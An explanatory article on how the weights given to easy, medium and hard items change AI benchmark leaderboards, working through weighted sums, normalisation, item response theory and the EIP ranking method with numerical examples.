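# How weighting across task difficulty tiers reshuffles rankings of AI systems

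## How weights can change a ranking

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and a leaderboard ranks the systems by score. The score is usually one number, although the tasks may range from questions that every current system answers correctly to problems that nearly all of them fail. Someone has to decide how much the tasks at each level of difficulty count towards the score. When two systems are strong at different levels, that decision can determine which ranks first. Most of the theory comes from statisticians and psychologists, who dealt with the same problem earlier in examinations, university league tables and indices of national development.

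An *item* is one question or task in a test. A *difficulty tier* is a group of items that the test's makers have labelled or estimated as about equally hard. A *weight* is the share of the total score that an item, tier or whole benchmark can contribute. A *composite index* combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. A *rank reversal* happens when two systems change order because the scoring rule changed, even though their answers stayed the same. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides an evaluation into selecting items, scoring answers and aggregating item scores. Weights are formally part of aggregation, but item selection also sets them.

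### The weighted sum

For a test with tiers, the total score is

S = Σ wₜpₜ

where pₜ is the share of tier t's items that a system answered correctly, wₜ is the tier's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Take two invented models and a test in which half the items are easy, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent hard:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tier, % correct | 95 | 88 |
| Medium tier, % correct | 70 | 66 |
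| Hard tier, % correct | 10 | 25 |
| Total, weights 50/30/20 | 70.5 | 68.8 |
| Total, equal tier weights | 58.3 | 59.7 |

A leads under the first rule and B under the second. To find where the order flips, call the hard tier's weight h and keep easy to medium at 5:3. A's lead on the two easier tiers then averages (5 × 7 + 3 × 4) / 8 = 5.875 points, while B's lead on the hard tier is 15 points. The totals are level when

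5.875 × (1 − h) = 15 × h

which gives h = 5.875 / 20.875, or about 28 per cent. Below that weight A ranks first and above it B does. In general, if one system leads by d points on a tier and trails by an average of g points on the rest, the break-even weight for that tier is g / (g + d). A wide lead on a lightly weighted tier can therefore be enough.

On a test of 1,000 items, for example, A gets 705 right and B gets 688. A has 47 more correct answers than B in the easy and medium tiers, and B has 30 more than A in the hard tier, so the two tie when a hard item counts 47/30, or about 1.57, times as much as an easier one. Whether hard items deserve extra weight is a separate question for item response theory, which uses statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together. The calculation also treats the scores as exact, but on 1,000 items a gap of 1.7 percentage points is only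 about one standard error if the two systems' errors are independent. Two real systems with these scores might therefore swap places on a new set of items even if the weights stayed the same.

### When no weights can reverse the order

The gap between the total scores of systems A and B is Σ wₜ(aₜ − bₜ), where wₜ is the weight on tier t and aₜ and bₜ are the systems' scores on that tier. If A scores at least as high as B on every tier and higher on at least one, A *dominates* B. No set of non-negative weights can then put B ahead, because no term in the sum is negative. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two systems only if each scores higher than the other on at least one tier.

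This can narrow a disagreement about weights considerably. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should carry. Policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. But for all but eight of the candidates, another bullet was at least as good on both counts and better on one, so any weighting would have picked one of the eight.

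When one system dominates another by scoring higher on every tier, reweighting the tiers cannot reverse their order, but reweighting items within a tier could, because the leading system may still trail on particular items. This protection also requires both systems to have answered the same items. Suppose system C answers 90 per cent of easy items and 30 per cent of hard ones correctly, and system D 85 and 25 per cent. If C attempted 20 easy and 80 hard items while D attempted 80 easy and 20 hard, their plain averages are 42 and 73 per cent. D has the higher average despite doing worse on both tiers, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

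*StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on running a live-commerce store, shows that changing the weights can move some models in a ranking and leave others in place. Its official total gives 70 per cent to business results, 20 to reliability and 10 to continuity. A sensitivity check recomputes the totals of seven models at 50/40/10 and on business results alone. The top four places and the last stay the same under all three rules. Because the totals are weighted sums, a reader can work out the component scores from them. Each of the top four models is ahead of the next on both business results and reliability, and all the models score close to full marks on continuity.

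Fifth and sixth place can swap when the weights change. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol on business results, 0.440 to 0.398, but trails it on reliability by about 0.08. Its overall score is higher at the official weights, 0.552 to 0.538, and lower at 50/40/10, 0.608 to 0.619. The order flips when reliability gets about 30 per cent of the weight.

### The weights in a plain average

A plain average over all items still weights the tiers, by the number of items in each. In the example, it matches the 50/30/20 rule because the test's makers happened to write items in those proportions. If they had written 320 hard items instead of 200, with the same success rates, the plain average would have ranked B first.

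Composite indices inherit the problem one level up. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) spells it out for a public leaderboard that averages nine scores, seven from language tasks and two from comparisons with human behaviour. If N is the mean of the seven and H the mean of the two, the plain average equals (7N + 2H) / 9. Each score counts equally, and so the language tasks as a group get 78 per cent of the weight. (Even so, the model with the best language mean, 53.59, does not have the best overall score, because it is weaker on human behaviour.)

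One remedy is to average within each group first. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) does this, so that a benchmark with many metrics counts no more than a benchmark with one. It still warns that the order of systems depends heavily on which datasets are in the survey, and rightly so, because giving each benchmark equal weight is also a choice. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), switching from pooled results to equal benchmark weights changed parts of the order, mostly on the negative metrics. On the positive metrics, leaving out either of two component benchmarks reversed the model Terra's small lead over the model Luna. Terra kept its lead on the negative metrics whichever benchmark was left out.

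### Putting scores on a common scale

Benchmarks often report scores in different units, or in very different ranges of the same unit. *Normalisation* rescales these scores to a common scale before they are added up. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013), a study of composite indices such as university league tables, describes the two usual methods. Min–max normalisation subtracts the lowest score in the field and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so each benchmark's scores run from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so each benchmark's scores have the same spread.

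Either method can reorder systems by itself. Suppose the scores of all the systems compared, including A and B, range from 50 to 95 on the easy tier, 30 to 70 on the medium tier and 0 to 25 on the hard tier. After min–max normalisation, A scores 1, 1 and 0.4, and B scores 0.84, 0.9 and 1. With the original weights of 50/30/20, B now leads by 89.2 to 88.0 on a 100-point scale. Normalisation stretches the hard tier's 25-point range to the full scale, so each raw point on that tier counts for more. The result is equivalent to weighting the raw percentages roughly 42/28/30.

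If a third system joins that solves half of the hard items and sets no record in any other tier, the hard tier's range becomes 0 to 50. A then retakes the lead, 84.0 to 79.2, even though neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

The tutorial *Add or Multiply?* warns that the choice of normalisation can lead to markedly different rankings, and recommends multiplying the components instead, because a change of units then cancels out. But multiplication also favours some patterns of scores over others. With the weights 50/30/20 as exponents, B beats A by 62.8 to 55.3, because A's 10 per cent on the hard tier lowers a product much more than it lowers a sum.

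### Nominal and effective weight

The number in the formula is a component's *nominal* weight. Its *effective* weight is how much it actually moves the ranking, and that depends on how far the systems' scores on it differ. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated, and publication scores have a variance of 7 against 1 for the others, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the total. The other two account for a ninth each. (The article prints a smaller figure for these two, but its general formula gives a ninth.)

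Equalising the spreads is not enough either. If all three variances are 1 but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each of them explains about 66 per cent of the variance in the total, while publications explain only 23 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because they overlap. A faculty member could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though the formula weights them equally.

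A measure from psychometrics, which Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968, makes the idea exact. The effective weight of component i is

εᵢ = cov(y, wᵢxᵢ) / var(y)

where xᵢ is the component's score, wᵢ its nominal weight and y the total. The effective weights add up to 1. One of them can be negative, which is a reason why Paruolo and colleagues prefer a related measure, the fraction by which the total's variance would shrink on average if one could hold the component fixed.

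A benchmark loses effective weight when it becomes *saturated*, meaning that the leading systems all score near the maximum. A familiar example is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models exceed 90 per cent on MMLU and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score. An index that still gave MMLU a quarter of the total weight would add nearly the same number of points to each leading system's score.

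Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CSWBench*, provide complete figures for such a component. Their benchmark has models write Chinese stories that switch into English, and adds up four scores out of 5. One of them, Licensing, checks whether a character could plausibly make the switch at all, and in the short-story setting nearly every switch passes. Applying the formula above to the published scores of the twelve models gives:

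| Component | Nominal weight | Range over twelve models | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 25% | 4.938–4.999 | 3% |
| Contextual appropriateness | 25% | 3.075–3.357 | 14% |
| Functional gain | 25% | 2.983–3.362 | 19% |
| Whole-text quality | 25% | 2.629–3.819 | 65% |

Removing Licensing leaves all twelve models in the same order. Min–max normalisation would restore its weight, but only by stretching a spread of 0.06 points to the full scale, so tiny differences between models in Licensing would count as much as large ones in whole-text quality. Effective weights describe the models as a group and don't necessarily apply to every pair. For example, whole-text quality accounts for only about a third of the 0.036-point gap between the top two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

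In one 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20 per cent but about 9 per cent of the measured importance. Paruolo and colleagues tried to correct such gaps in six well-known indices by choosing nominal weights that would produce the intended effective ones. They found that in most instances the correlations among the components made this impossible without negative weights.

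### Why weights often matter little

There is also a well-supported argument that the choice of weights often matters little. In *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938), S. S. Wilks proved that when there are enough components that correlate positively with one another, almost any two sets of weights produce nearly the same totals. AI benchmarks often meet this condition, since a system that is good at one tends to be good at others.

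Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, also argued that equal weights lose little even when someone knows the best ones. Wainer's theorem concerns k uncorrelated, standardised components whose ideal weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Setting them all to 0.5 loses on average k/48 of the variance explained (the article incorrectly gives k/96), which is small for a handful of components. Dawes gave practical evidence from a study that used ten variables to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students. Predictions using the best possible weights had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades, compared with 0.60 for equal weights and an average of 0.51 for random weights of the right sign. Human judges' predictions from the same information had a correlation of 0.33. Dawes described the problem of finding the best weights as having a "flat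 maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones do about as well as the best. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated.

Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, was less impressed, and showed that the premises of Wainer's theorem can hold for at most three components. Rozeboom's replacement is more useful. The squared correlation between a weighted and an unweighted total is roughly

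ρ² ≈ 1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

where v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and α measures the components' internal consistency, which rises with their number and their average correlation. The approximation can fail badly when the components reflect two strong and separate abilities and the weights happen to favour one of them.

In the three-tier example, v² is 0.14 for the weights 50/30/20. If the tiers have equal spreads and correlate at 0.7 across the field, α is 0.875, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.99 between the totals under 50/30/20 and under equal weights. A and B still change places, although the two rules are practically the same by that measure.

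Two weighting rules can be highly correlated and still rank the leading systems differently, because a correlation compares the disagreement between the rules with the spread of the whole field, from the weakest system to the strongest. If totals have a standard deviation of 15 points and the correlation is 0.99, switching rules can still shift the gap between two systems by a typical 3 points. That would not threaten a 20-point lead, but it can easily erase a lead of 1.7 points, and leaders at the frontier are often about that close. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes from Wilks's theorem that weights make no difference even when an employer picks from the top of the list. That is reasonable for someone hiring fifty people, because a swap between neighbours rarely changes who is hired. On a leaderboard, though, a swap between the top two systems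 changes which one is first.

*Kendall's tau*, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, can also be high when the leader changes. It is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, removed the most redundant of six benchmarks from a leaderboard of 4,576 models. Its scores correlated at 0.96 with those of another benchmark in the set. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946, which means that fewer than 3 per cent of pairs had switched order. But the leader fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 ranks. Drawing the six weights at random also often changes the leader.

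Changing the weights can also leave first place unchanged. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), a benchmark for code that records what a program is doing, tested 512 combinations of changes to its scoring weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all of them. The only swaps were between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, neighbours in the middle of the table, on two of the programming languages. All the variations kept the components in their original order of importance, so changing that order might have altered the ranking more.

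## Whether hard questions should count for more: item response theory and the EIP ranking

In the three-tier example, model B overtakes model A once a hard item counts about 1.57 times as much as an easier one. *Item response theory* (IRT) addresses whether hard items should count for more by estimating test-takers' abilities and items' properties together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The simplest IRT model gives no extra credit for hard items, even though fewer systems can solve them, and more elaborate models give it only in particular circumstances. EIP, a 2026 method for ranking AI systems, gives hard items much more credit than easy ones. It ranked one system above another that had answered 50% more questions correctly.

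### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. *py-irt* (2022), which describes a software library for fitting such models, writes the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 95 per cent when it is three units above.

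Suppose that several systems all answer the same items, and let xᵢ be 1 if a system gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The logarithm of the probability of all its answers together is

θ Σ xᵢ − Σ xᵢbᵢ − Σ log(1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

The estimated ability is the θ that makes this expression largest. The middle term depends on which items the system got right, but it doesn't contain θ, so it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak. The last term is the same for every system. Estimates can therefore differ between systems only through Σ xᵢ, the number of correct answers. This number is a *sufficient statistic*. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) explains that this means no other statistic adds any information about the ability. Two systems with the same number correct get the same estimate, and a higher number always gives a higher estimate.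 A has 705 correct answers and B has 688, so A stays ahead.

The Rasch model gives two systems with the same total the same ability estimate, even if one solved a harder item, which seems more impressive. That system must also have missed an easier item, and the two effects cancel exactly. If an easy and a hard item are 3 units apart in difficulty, a system is about 20 times (e³) less likely to solve only the hard one than only the easy one, whatever its ability. Solving only the hard one is therefore unusual enough to justify checking the items, but it is not evidence of higher ability.

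### Weighting by discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item a *discrimination* a, which sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability near the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The term θ Σ aᵢxᵢ now decides the estimate, so each correct answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination, and difficulty again doesn't affect the weight. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) expresses this as credit per item, which is 1 under the Rasch model and, under the two-parameter model, the item's discrimination divided by the average. In the three-tier example, B would therefore overtake A only if the hard items discriminated more than 1.57 times as sharply as the others.

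Harder items do not necessarily discriminate more sharply. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted PSN-IRT, a neural-network version of IRT, to 12 models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They ranked the benchmarks by average difficulty and by average discrimination, and the two rankings have a correlation of exactly zero. MATH, a set of competition problems, ranked fourth in difficulty and first in discrimination, while GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranked third in difficulty and last in discrimination. An item can be hard because it is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, and strong systems will then hardly do better on it than weak ones. Twelve models are few for estimating several parameters per item, so the averages deserve more trust than the values for single items.

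If discrimination supplies the weights, rankings by ability and by plain accuracy should differ more on benchmarks where discrimination varies more. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, found this across seven benchmarks. The more the items' discriminations varied, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean, the lower the correlation between the two rankings, both for all models and for the top fifth. This measure of variation is the v in Rozeboom's formula, with discriminations as the weights, so the result is roughly what the formula implies. It confirms that the choice of ranking matters more on some benchmarks than on others, but it can't show which ranking is better.

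### Guessing and slips

On a multiple-choice test, even a test-taker who knows nothing gets some items right. The three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing parameter c, the chance that a test-taker of very low ability answers correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model, and also making all the discriminations equal gives the Rasch model. In *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test* (1967), Frederic Lord was already using the three-parameter model to study the test's best scoring weights.

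The credit for a correct answer is now

a(P − c) / (P(1 − c))

which, as *Microstate Response Model* notes, matches a result that Birnbaum published in 1968. The formula has a simple interpretation. Suppose that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, and that a guess is right with probability c. Then the credit is the discrimination multiplied by the probability that a correct answer came from knowledge. For an item with four options and a discrimination of 1, the credit falls quickly as the item gets harder for the test-taker:

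| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Credit for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 91% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 63% | 0.80 |
| −2 | 34% | 0.35 |
| −3 | 29% | 0.17 |

So if items differ only in difficulty, this model gives a weak test-taker less credit for a hard item than for an easy one. No fixed set of weights is right for everybody, because the credit depends on the ability being estimated. Benjamin Wright, a prominent advocate of the Rasch model, objected that the 3-PL model treats everyone who takes an item as a potential guesser. In *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation* (Wright, 1995), he argued for dealing with the few people who benefit from lucky guesses and leaving everyone else alone. The objection is weaker for AI benchmarks, where AI systems usually choose an option whether or not they can solve the question.

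Systems can also get items wrong by accident. PSN-IRT has a fourth parameter, which Zhou and colleagues call feasibility, for the highest chance any system can have of answering an item correctly. It is below 1 if, for instance, the question is too vague to have a clear answer. Feasibility does give hard items relatively more weight, but only for strong systems. When a strong system misses an easy item, the item may well be at fault, so the miss should count for less. If feasibility is 0.95 and there is no guessing, an item at the system's own level keeps 95 per cent of its weight, while an item three units easier keeps 50 per cent.

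### When difficulty does matter

The Rasch model can ignore difficulty when ranking systems only because they have all answered the same items. Systems C and D in the Simpson's paradox example did not answer the same items. C did better on both tiers but had the lower average because it attempted mostly hard items. The Rasch estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, and the expected number is lower on a harder set. If the hard items are 3 units harder than the easy ones, C's estimated ability is 2.16 units above the difficulty of the easy items and D's is 1.78 units above it, so C correctly ranks higher. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly uses difficulty to compare systems that took different benchmarks.

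*Adaptive testing* gives each system different items on purpose. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built such a test, ATLAS, from the answers of more than 3,000 models. They first fitted the three-parameter model to a bank of items. A new system starts with an assumed ability of 0 and gets an item of about that difficulty. After each answer, the program updates the ability estimate and calculates each remaining item's *Fisher information*, which measures how much an answer to it would sharpen the estimate. It picks the next item at random from the five with the most information. The test ends when the standard error is small enough, after at least 30 items and at most 500.

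Under the two-parameter model, Fisher information equals a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the system has an even chance of answering correctly. Strong and weak systems therefore both get items near their own level, and both may get about half of them right. The percentage correct is then weak evidence of ability, and most of the evidence comes from the difficulty of the items. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, ATLAS used an average of only 41 items from a bank of 5,600. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, on a scale from about −3 to 3. But the item parameters go out of date. When the researchers fitted them on one science benchmark to models released before May 2024 and then tested later models, the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at the strictest stopping rule.

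Difficulty also matters when choosing items for a fixed test. Zhou and colleagues chose 1,000 of their items and compared the resulting ranking of the stronger models with one based on people's votes. Kendall's tau was 0.24 when they used all the items and 0.90 when they chose the ones with the most Fisher information. These figures are consistent with a comparison of seven models, in which the full set would order 13 of the 21 pairs as the voters did and the chosen items would order 20. Choosing items by discrimination alone gave a tau of only 0.38. Those items separated weak models from strong ones sharply, but all the strong models got the same score on them. An item can help rank the strongest models only if it is hard enough that some of them fail it.

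### Equal accuracy and unequal ability

Li and colleagues report two models that each answered 83.3 per cent of items correctly on WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. ATLAS's underlying statistical model gives the first an ability of 1.2 and the second 0.6. When the researchers sorted the items into ten groups by difficulty, the first model did better in groups 6 to 9 and the second in groups 1 to 4.

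They give two reasons for the gap. One is that the harder items in this bank discriminate more sharply. This can account for the gap, and lower guessing parameters on the harder items could add to it. On a benchmark whose hard items discriminate poorly, the same two patterns of answers could lead to the opposite order. The other reason is that correct answers to hard items are strong evidence of high ability, while correct answers to easy items are expected. This isn't enough by itself, because the first model also missed more of the easy items, and the Rasch model would have given both the same estimate. If all the items had the same discrimination and guessing parameter, the three-parameter model would have put the second model ahead, since it gives less credit for hard items.

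Some evidence suggests that such differences are more than noise. The researchers split each of five benchmarks into random halves and ranked the models on each half. On all five, the two halves agreed more closely when models were ranked by ability than by accuracy. The largest improvement was on WinoGrande, where the correlation rose from 0.943 to 0.981. Rankings by ability also carried over better between related benchmarks, for example from college to high-school chemistry (0.904, against 0.439 for accuracy).

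Their headline figure is that 23 to 31 per cent of models move by more than 10 places, but 10 places is only about a third of 1 per cent of a table of more than 3,000 models. Many models are also tied on accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because its 1,306 items allow at most 1,307 different scores. Ability and accuracy still correlate at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag.

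### How EIP works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RankLLM*, start from the view that solving a hard question should earn more than solving an easy one. They have since renamed the method EIP, for Empirical Interaction Propagation. It gives each question a difficulty score and each model a competency score, and calculates each kind of score from the other:

difficulty of q = 0.85 × Σ (competency of m / F(m)) + 0.15 / Q

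competency of m = 0.85 × Σ (difficulty of q / S(q)) + 0.15 / M

The first sum runs over the models that failed question q, and F(m) is the number of questions that model m failed. The second sum runs over the questions that model m solved, and S(q) is the number of models that solved question q. Q is the number of questions, and M is the number of models.

The calculation begins with equal scores for all questions and all models. In each round, every model passes its competency score in equal parts to the questions it failed. Every question then passes its new difficulty score in equal parts to the models that solved it. The constants at the end give every question and model a small share regardless of the answers, which guarantees that the scores settle on a single solution. PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages, works on the same principle. The scores settle after about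 nine rounds. The researchers excluded the roughly 2 per cent of questions that every model solved or every model failed.

A hard question pays twice over in this scheme, because it has a higher difficulty score and fewer models share it. The authors' own simulation shows how steep the scale can be. Five invented models answer 100 questions, and dividing the average difficulty score in each group by the average number of models that solved a question gives the approximate credit for one correct answer:

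| Questions | Average difficulty score | Average number of solvers | Credit for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 easy | 18.2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 21 medium | 73.4 | 3 | 24.5 |
| 9 hard | 98.6 | 1 | 98.6 |

A correct answer to a hard question counts as much as about four correct answers to medium questions or more than twenty to easy ones. Weights close to these would put B far ahead of A in the three-tier example.

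### Two reversals among older models

Zhang and colleagues applied EIP to 30 models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. Kendall's tau between the EIP ranking and the accuracy ranking was 0.849, so about 33 of the 435 pairs of models changed order. In an appendix, they give 0.876 and report that no model moved by more than four places. All 30 models date from 2024, so the results are useful for understanding the scoring rule but don't show which systems lead today.

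In one reversal near the top of the ranking, EIP scored Gemini-1.5-Pro at 92.8 and GPT-4o at 88.3, although GPT-4o had higher accuracy. The paper gives two conflicting explanations. According to the main text, Gemini-1.5-Pro answered 5 per cent more of the medium and hard questions. According to an appendix, it was 0.6 per cent ahead on hard questions but 2.9 per cent behind on medium ones. If the appendix is right, a very small lead on hard questions outweighed both a larger deficit on medium ones and a lower total, which is possible only because the scale is so steep.

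The other reversal is much stranger. EIP ranks Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which has 15.7 billion, although Qwen2-0.5B answered 20.2 per cent of all questions correctly and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite answered 30.5 per cent. According to the paper, Qwen2-0.5B answered 5.5 per cent of the hard questions correctly and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite only 2.4 per cent.

### Could guessing explain the second reversal?

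Three of the six benchmarks, which contain 64 per cent of the questions, are multiple choice. HellaSwag and GPQA offer four options, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, offers up to ten. A program that chose options at random would get about 3,900 of these questions right. Qwen2-0.5B got about 7,100 right in total, so more than half of its correct answers could have been lucky guesses. A fourth benchmark, BBH, is partly multiple choice, so guessing would produce some correct answers there too.

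Qwen2-0.5B's score of 5.5 per cent on the hard questions could also come from guessing. Random choice yields 10 per cent on questions with ten options, so it would yield 5.5 per cent on a set in which 55 per cent of the questions were of that kind and the rest required an open answer. The 5.5 per cent, and the 2.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, may instead be shares of each model's correct answers, since the accompanying chart shows how those answers divide among the levels of difficulty. In that case, they amount to about 390 hard questions for Qwen2-0.5B and 260 for DeepSeek-Chat-Lite. A model could get 390 right by guessing at about 3,900 questions with ten options, or fewer with four. MMLU-Pro alone has 12,032 questions, although it isn't clear how many of them count as hard.

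DeepSeek-Chat-Lite could guess too, so guessing explains the reversal only if it helps the weaker model more. It might, because a question gets a high difficulty score when competent models fail it, and on a multiple-choice question they may all have chosen the same misleading option. A model with some knowledge is likely to choose that option too, while one that picks at random is right a tenth of the time. Guessing is therefore a plausible explanation, but these figures don't prove it. Comparing the two models on the hard questions in MATH and GSM8K, which require open answers, would test it. If Qwen2-0.5B led there too, guessing could hardly be the reason.

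EIP has no guessing parameter, so it gives a lot of credit for lucky guesses. If all 30 models guessed at random on a question with ten options, on average three of them would be right, and those three would share the question's very high difficulty score. The three-parameter model would give a weak system very little credit for such an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that adding many weak models doesn't inflate the difficulty scores, because a weak model has a low competency score and divides it among many failures. But that check covers only the questions that weak models fail, so it doesn't address the credit they get for guessing correctly.

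Wrong answer keys cause similar trouble. Strong models fail a question whose key is wrong, and their failures add the most to its difficulty. On one question that 15 models got wrong, GPT-4o alone contributed 33 per cent of the difficulty that came from failures. Any model that matched a faulty key would get a large credit. Under the two-parameter model, such a question would have low discrimination and hardly count. Li and colleagues remove questions from their bank when success on them barely correlates with the total score.

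### Agreement with people about difficulty

Zhang and colleagues' main evidence for EIP is that its difficulty scores agree with human judgement. Twenty people, including two of the paper's authors, decided which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. EIP agreed with the majority on 90 per cent of the pairs, compared with 62.9 per cent for counting how many models failed each question and 50 to 53 per cent for three IRT models.

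With 70 pairs, the margin of error on the 90 per cent is about 7 percentage points, so EIP clearly does better than chance. It agreed much less with individual people, ranging from 37 to 74 per cent for the ten whose results appear on the conference poster by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, *EIP*. The result also depended on using a mixture of model sizes. When the researchers calculated difficulty from only small, only medium-sized or only large models, agreement with the majority fell to between 39 and 64 per cent.

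The comparison with IRT is less informative than it looks. Under the Rasch model, the number of test-takers who solve an item is a sufficient statistic for its difficulty. When every model answers every question, the Rasch model should therefore rank the questions in the same order as simple counting. Yet the two scored 50 and 62.9 per cent. The gap may exist because the fitting procedure didn't converge or because the two methods treated ties differently, but it can't reflect a difference in how well they capture difficulty.

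Even perfect agreement about difficulty wouldn't justify EIP's weights. The twenty people decided which of two questions was harder, and nobody asked them how many easy answers a hard one is worth. A rule that gave each hard question 1 per cent more credit than an easy one could put the questions in exactly the same order, and so would agree with people just as well as a rule that gave it twenty times as much. To test the weights, one would have to check whether the ranking of *models* predicts something of interest, such as how they do on new problems. (People and models don't always find the same things hard, either. On 500 problems from MATH, Qu and colleagues found that their difficulty estimates mostly rose with the levels that human annotators had assigned, but not in every subject.)

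### The case for rewarding hard answers

Hu and colleagues argue that plain accuracy hides whether a model can solve difficult problems or has mostly solved easy ones. They also defend the circular definitions, in which a question is hard if competent models fail it and a model is competent if it solves questions that other competent models can't. Nobody has to label anything by hand, and a claim that a question is hard can be refuted, because the question's score will fall if competent models consistently solve it. These are advantages over difficulty levels that one annotator assigned by intuition, but IRT has them too, because it also estimates difficulty from the answers alone.

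The simulation meant to show what EIP adds assumes that hard questions should count for more, which is the point at issue. Two of its five models answer 85 questions correctly. One gets 10 medium and 5 hard questions right, the other 11 medium and 4 hard, and the authors stipulate that the first is truly better. EIP ranks it first, while the Rasch model gives the two a tie, which the authors count as a failure. But the Rasch model should give a tie here. The two models also differ by only one medium and one hard question, and that difference could easily reverse on a new set of questions.

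There are better arguments for counting hard questions for more. Even within IRT, allowing for slips gives hard items more weight among strong systems. Another argument is that the common IRT models assume a single ability. If hard mathematics problems require a skill that easy ones don't, a total dominated by easy problems mostly measures something else, and a system weaker in the skill that easy problems test could be stronger in the one that hard problems require. Qu and colleagues name the single-ability assumption as a limitation of their own method and suggest models with several abilities as the next step.

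The best argument for giving hard questions more weight is that a user may value their answers more, whereas IRT weights answers by how much they reveal about a system's ability. Someone who wants help with unsolved research problems gains little from a system's thousandth correct answer to a school exercise, and may reasonably value one hard solution above twenty easy ones. EIP suits this purpose quite well because it divides by the number of solvers, which gives the most credit for what few other systems can do. For that user, the 20 to 1 rate could be right. But the rate should then depend on the user's needs, and under EIP it depends on which models are in the comparison. Each new model that solves a question reduces the credit of all the others that solved it. This hardly changed the order in the paper's tests, where adding an imaginary model that answered 99 per cent of the questions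 correctly moved none of the original 30 by more than two places.

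## Tests with labelled difficulty levels: FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and ARC-AGI-3

Under EIP, a question's difficulty depends on which models are being compared. A benchmark's makers can avoid this by labelling the difficulty of every item beforehand, using their own judgement or the results of human test-takers. They then have to decide how to use the labels. FrontierMath reports its hardest tier separately. LiveCodeBench Pro reports results for each of its three tiers as well as a rating, and ARC-AGI-3 combines its levels into one score that gives later levels more weight.

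### FrontierMath's two scores

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, introduced a set of original mathematics problems written by experts. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark and defines its tiers by the training a problem requires. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Tiers 1–3 contain 295 problems and Tier 4 contains 43. Twelve problems are public, so the reported scores are based on the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the 41 in Tier 4.

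Epoch publishes one FrontierMath score for Tiers 1–3 and another for Tier 4. Pooling the 326 private problems would give Tier 4 only 12.6 per cent of the weight. Giving the two scores equal weight would make one Tier 4 problem count as much as seven from Tiers 1–3.

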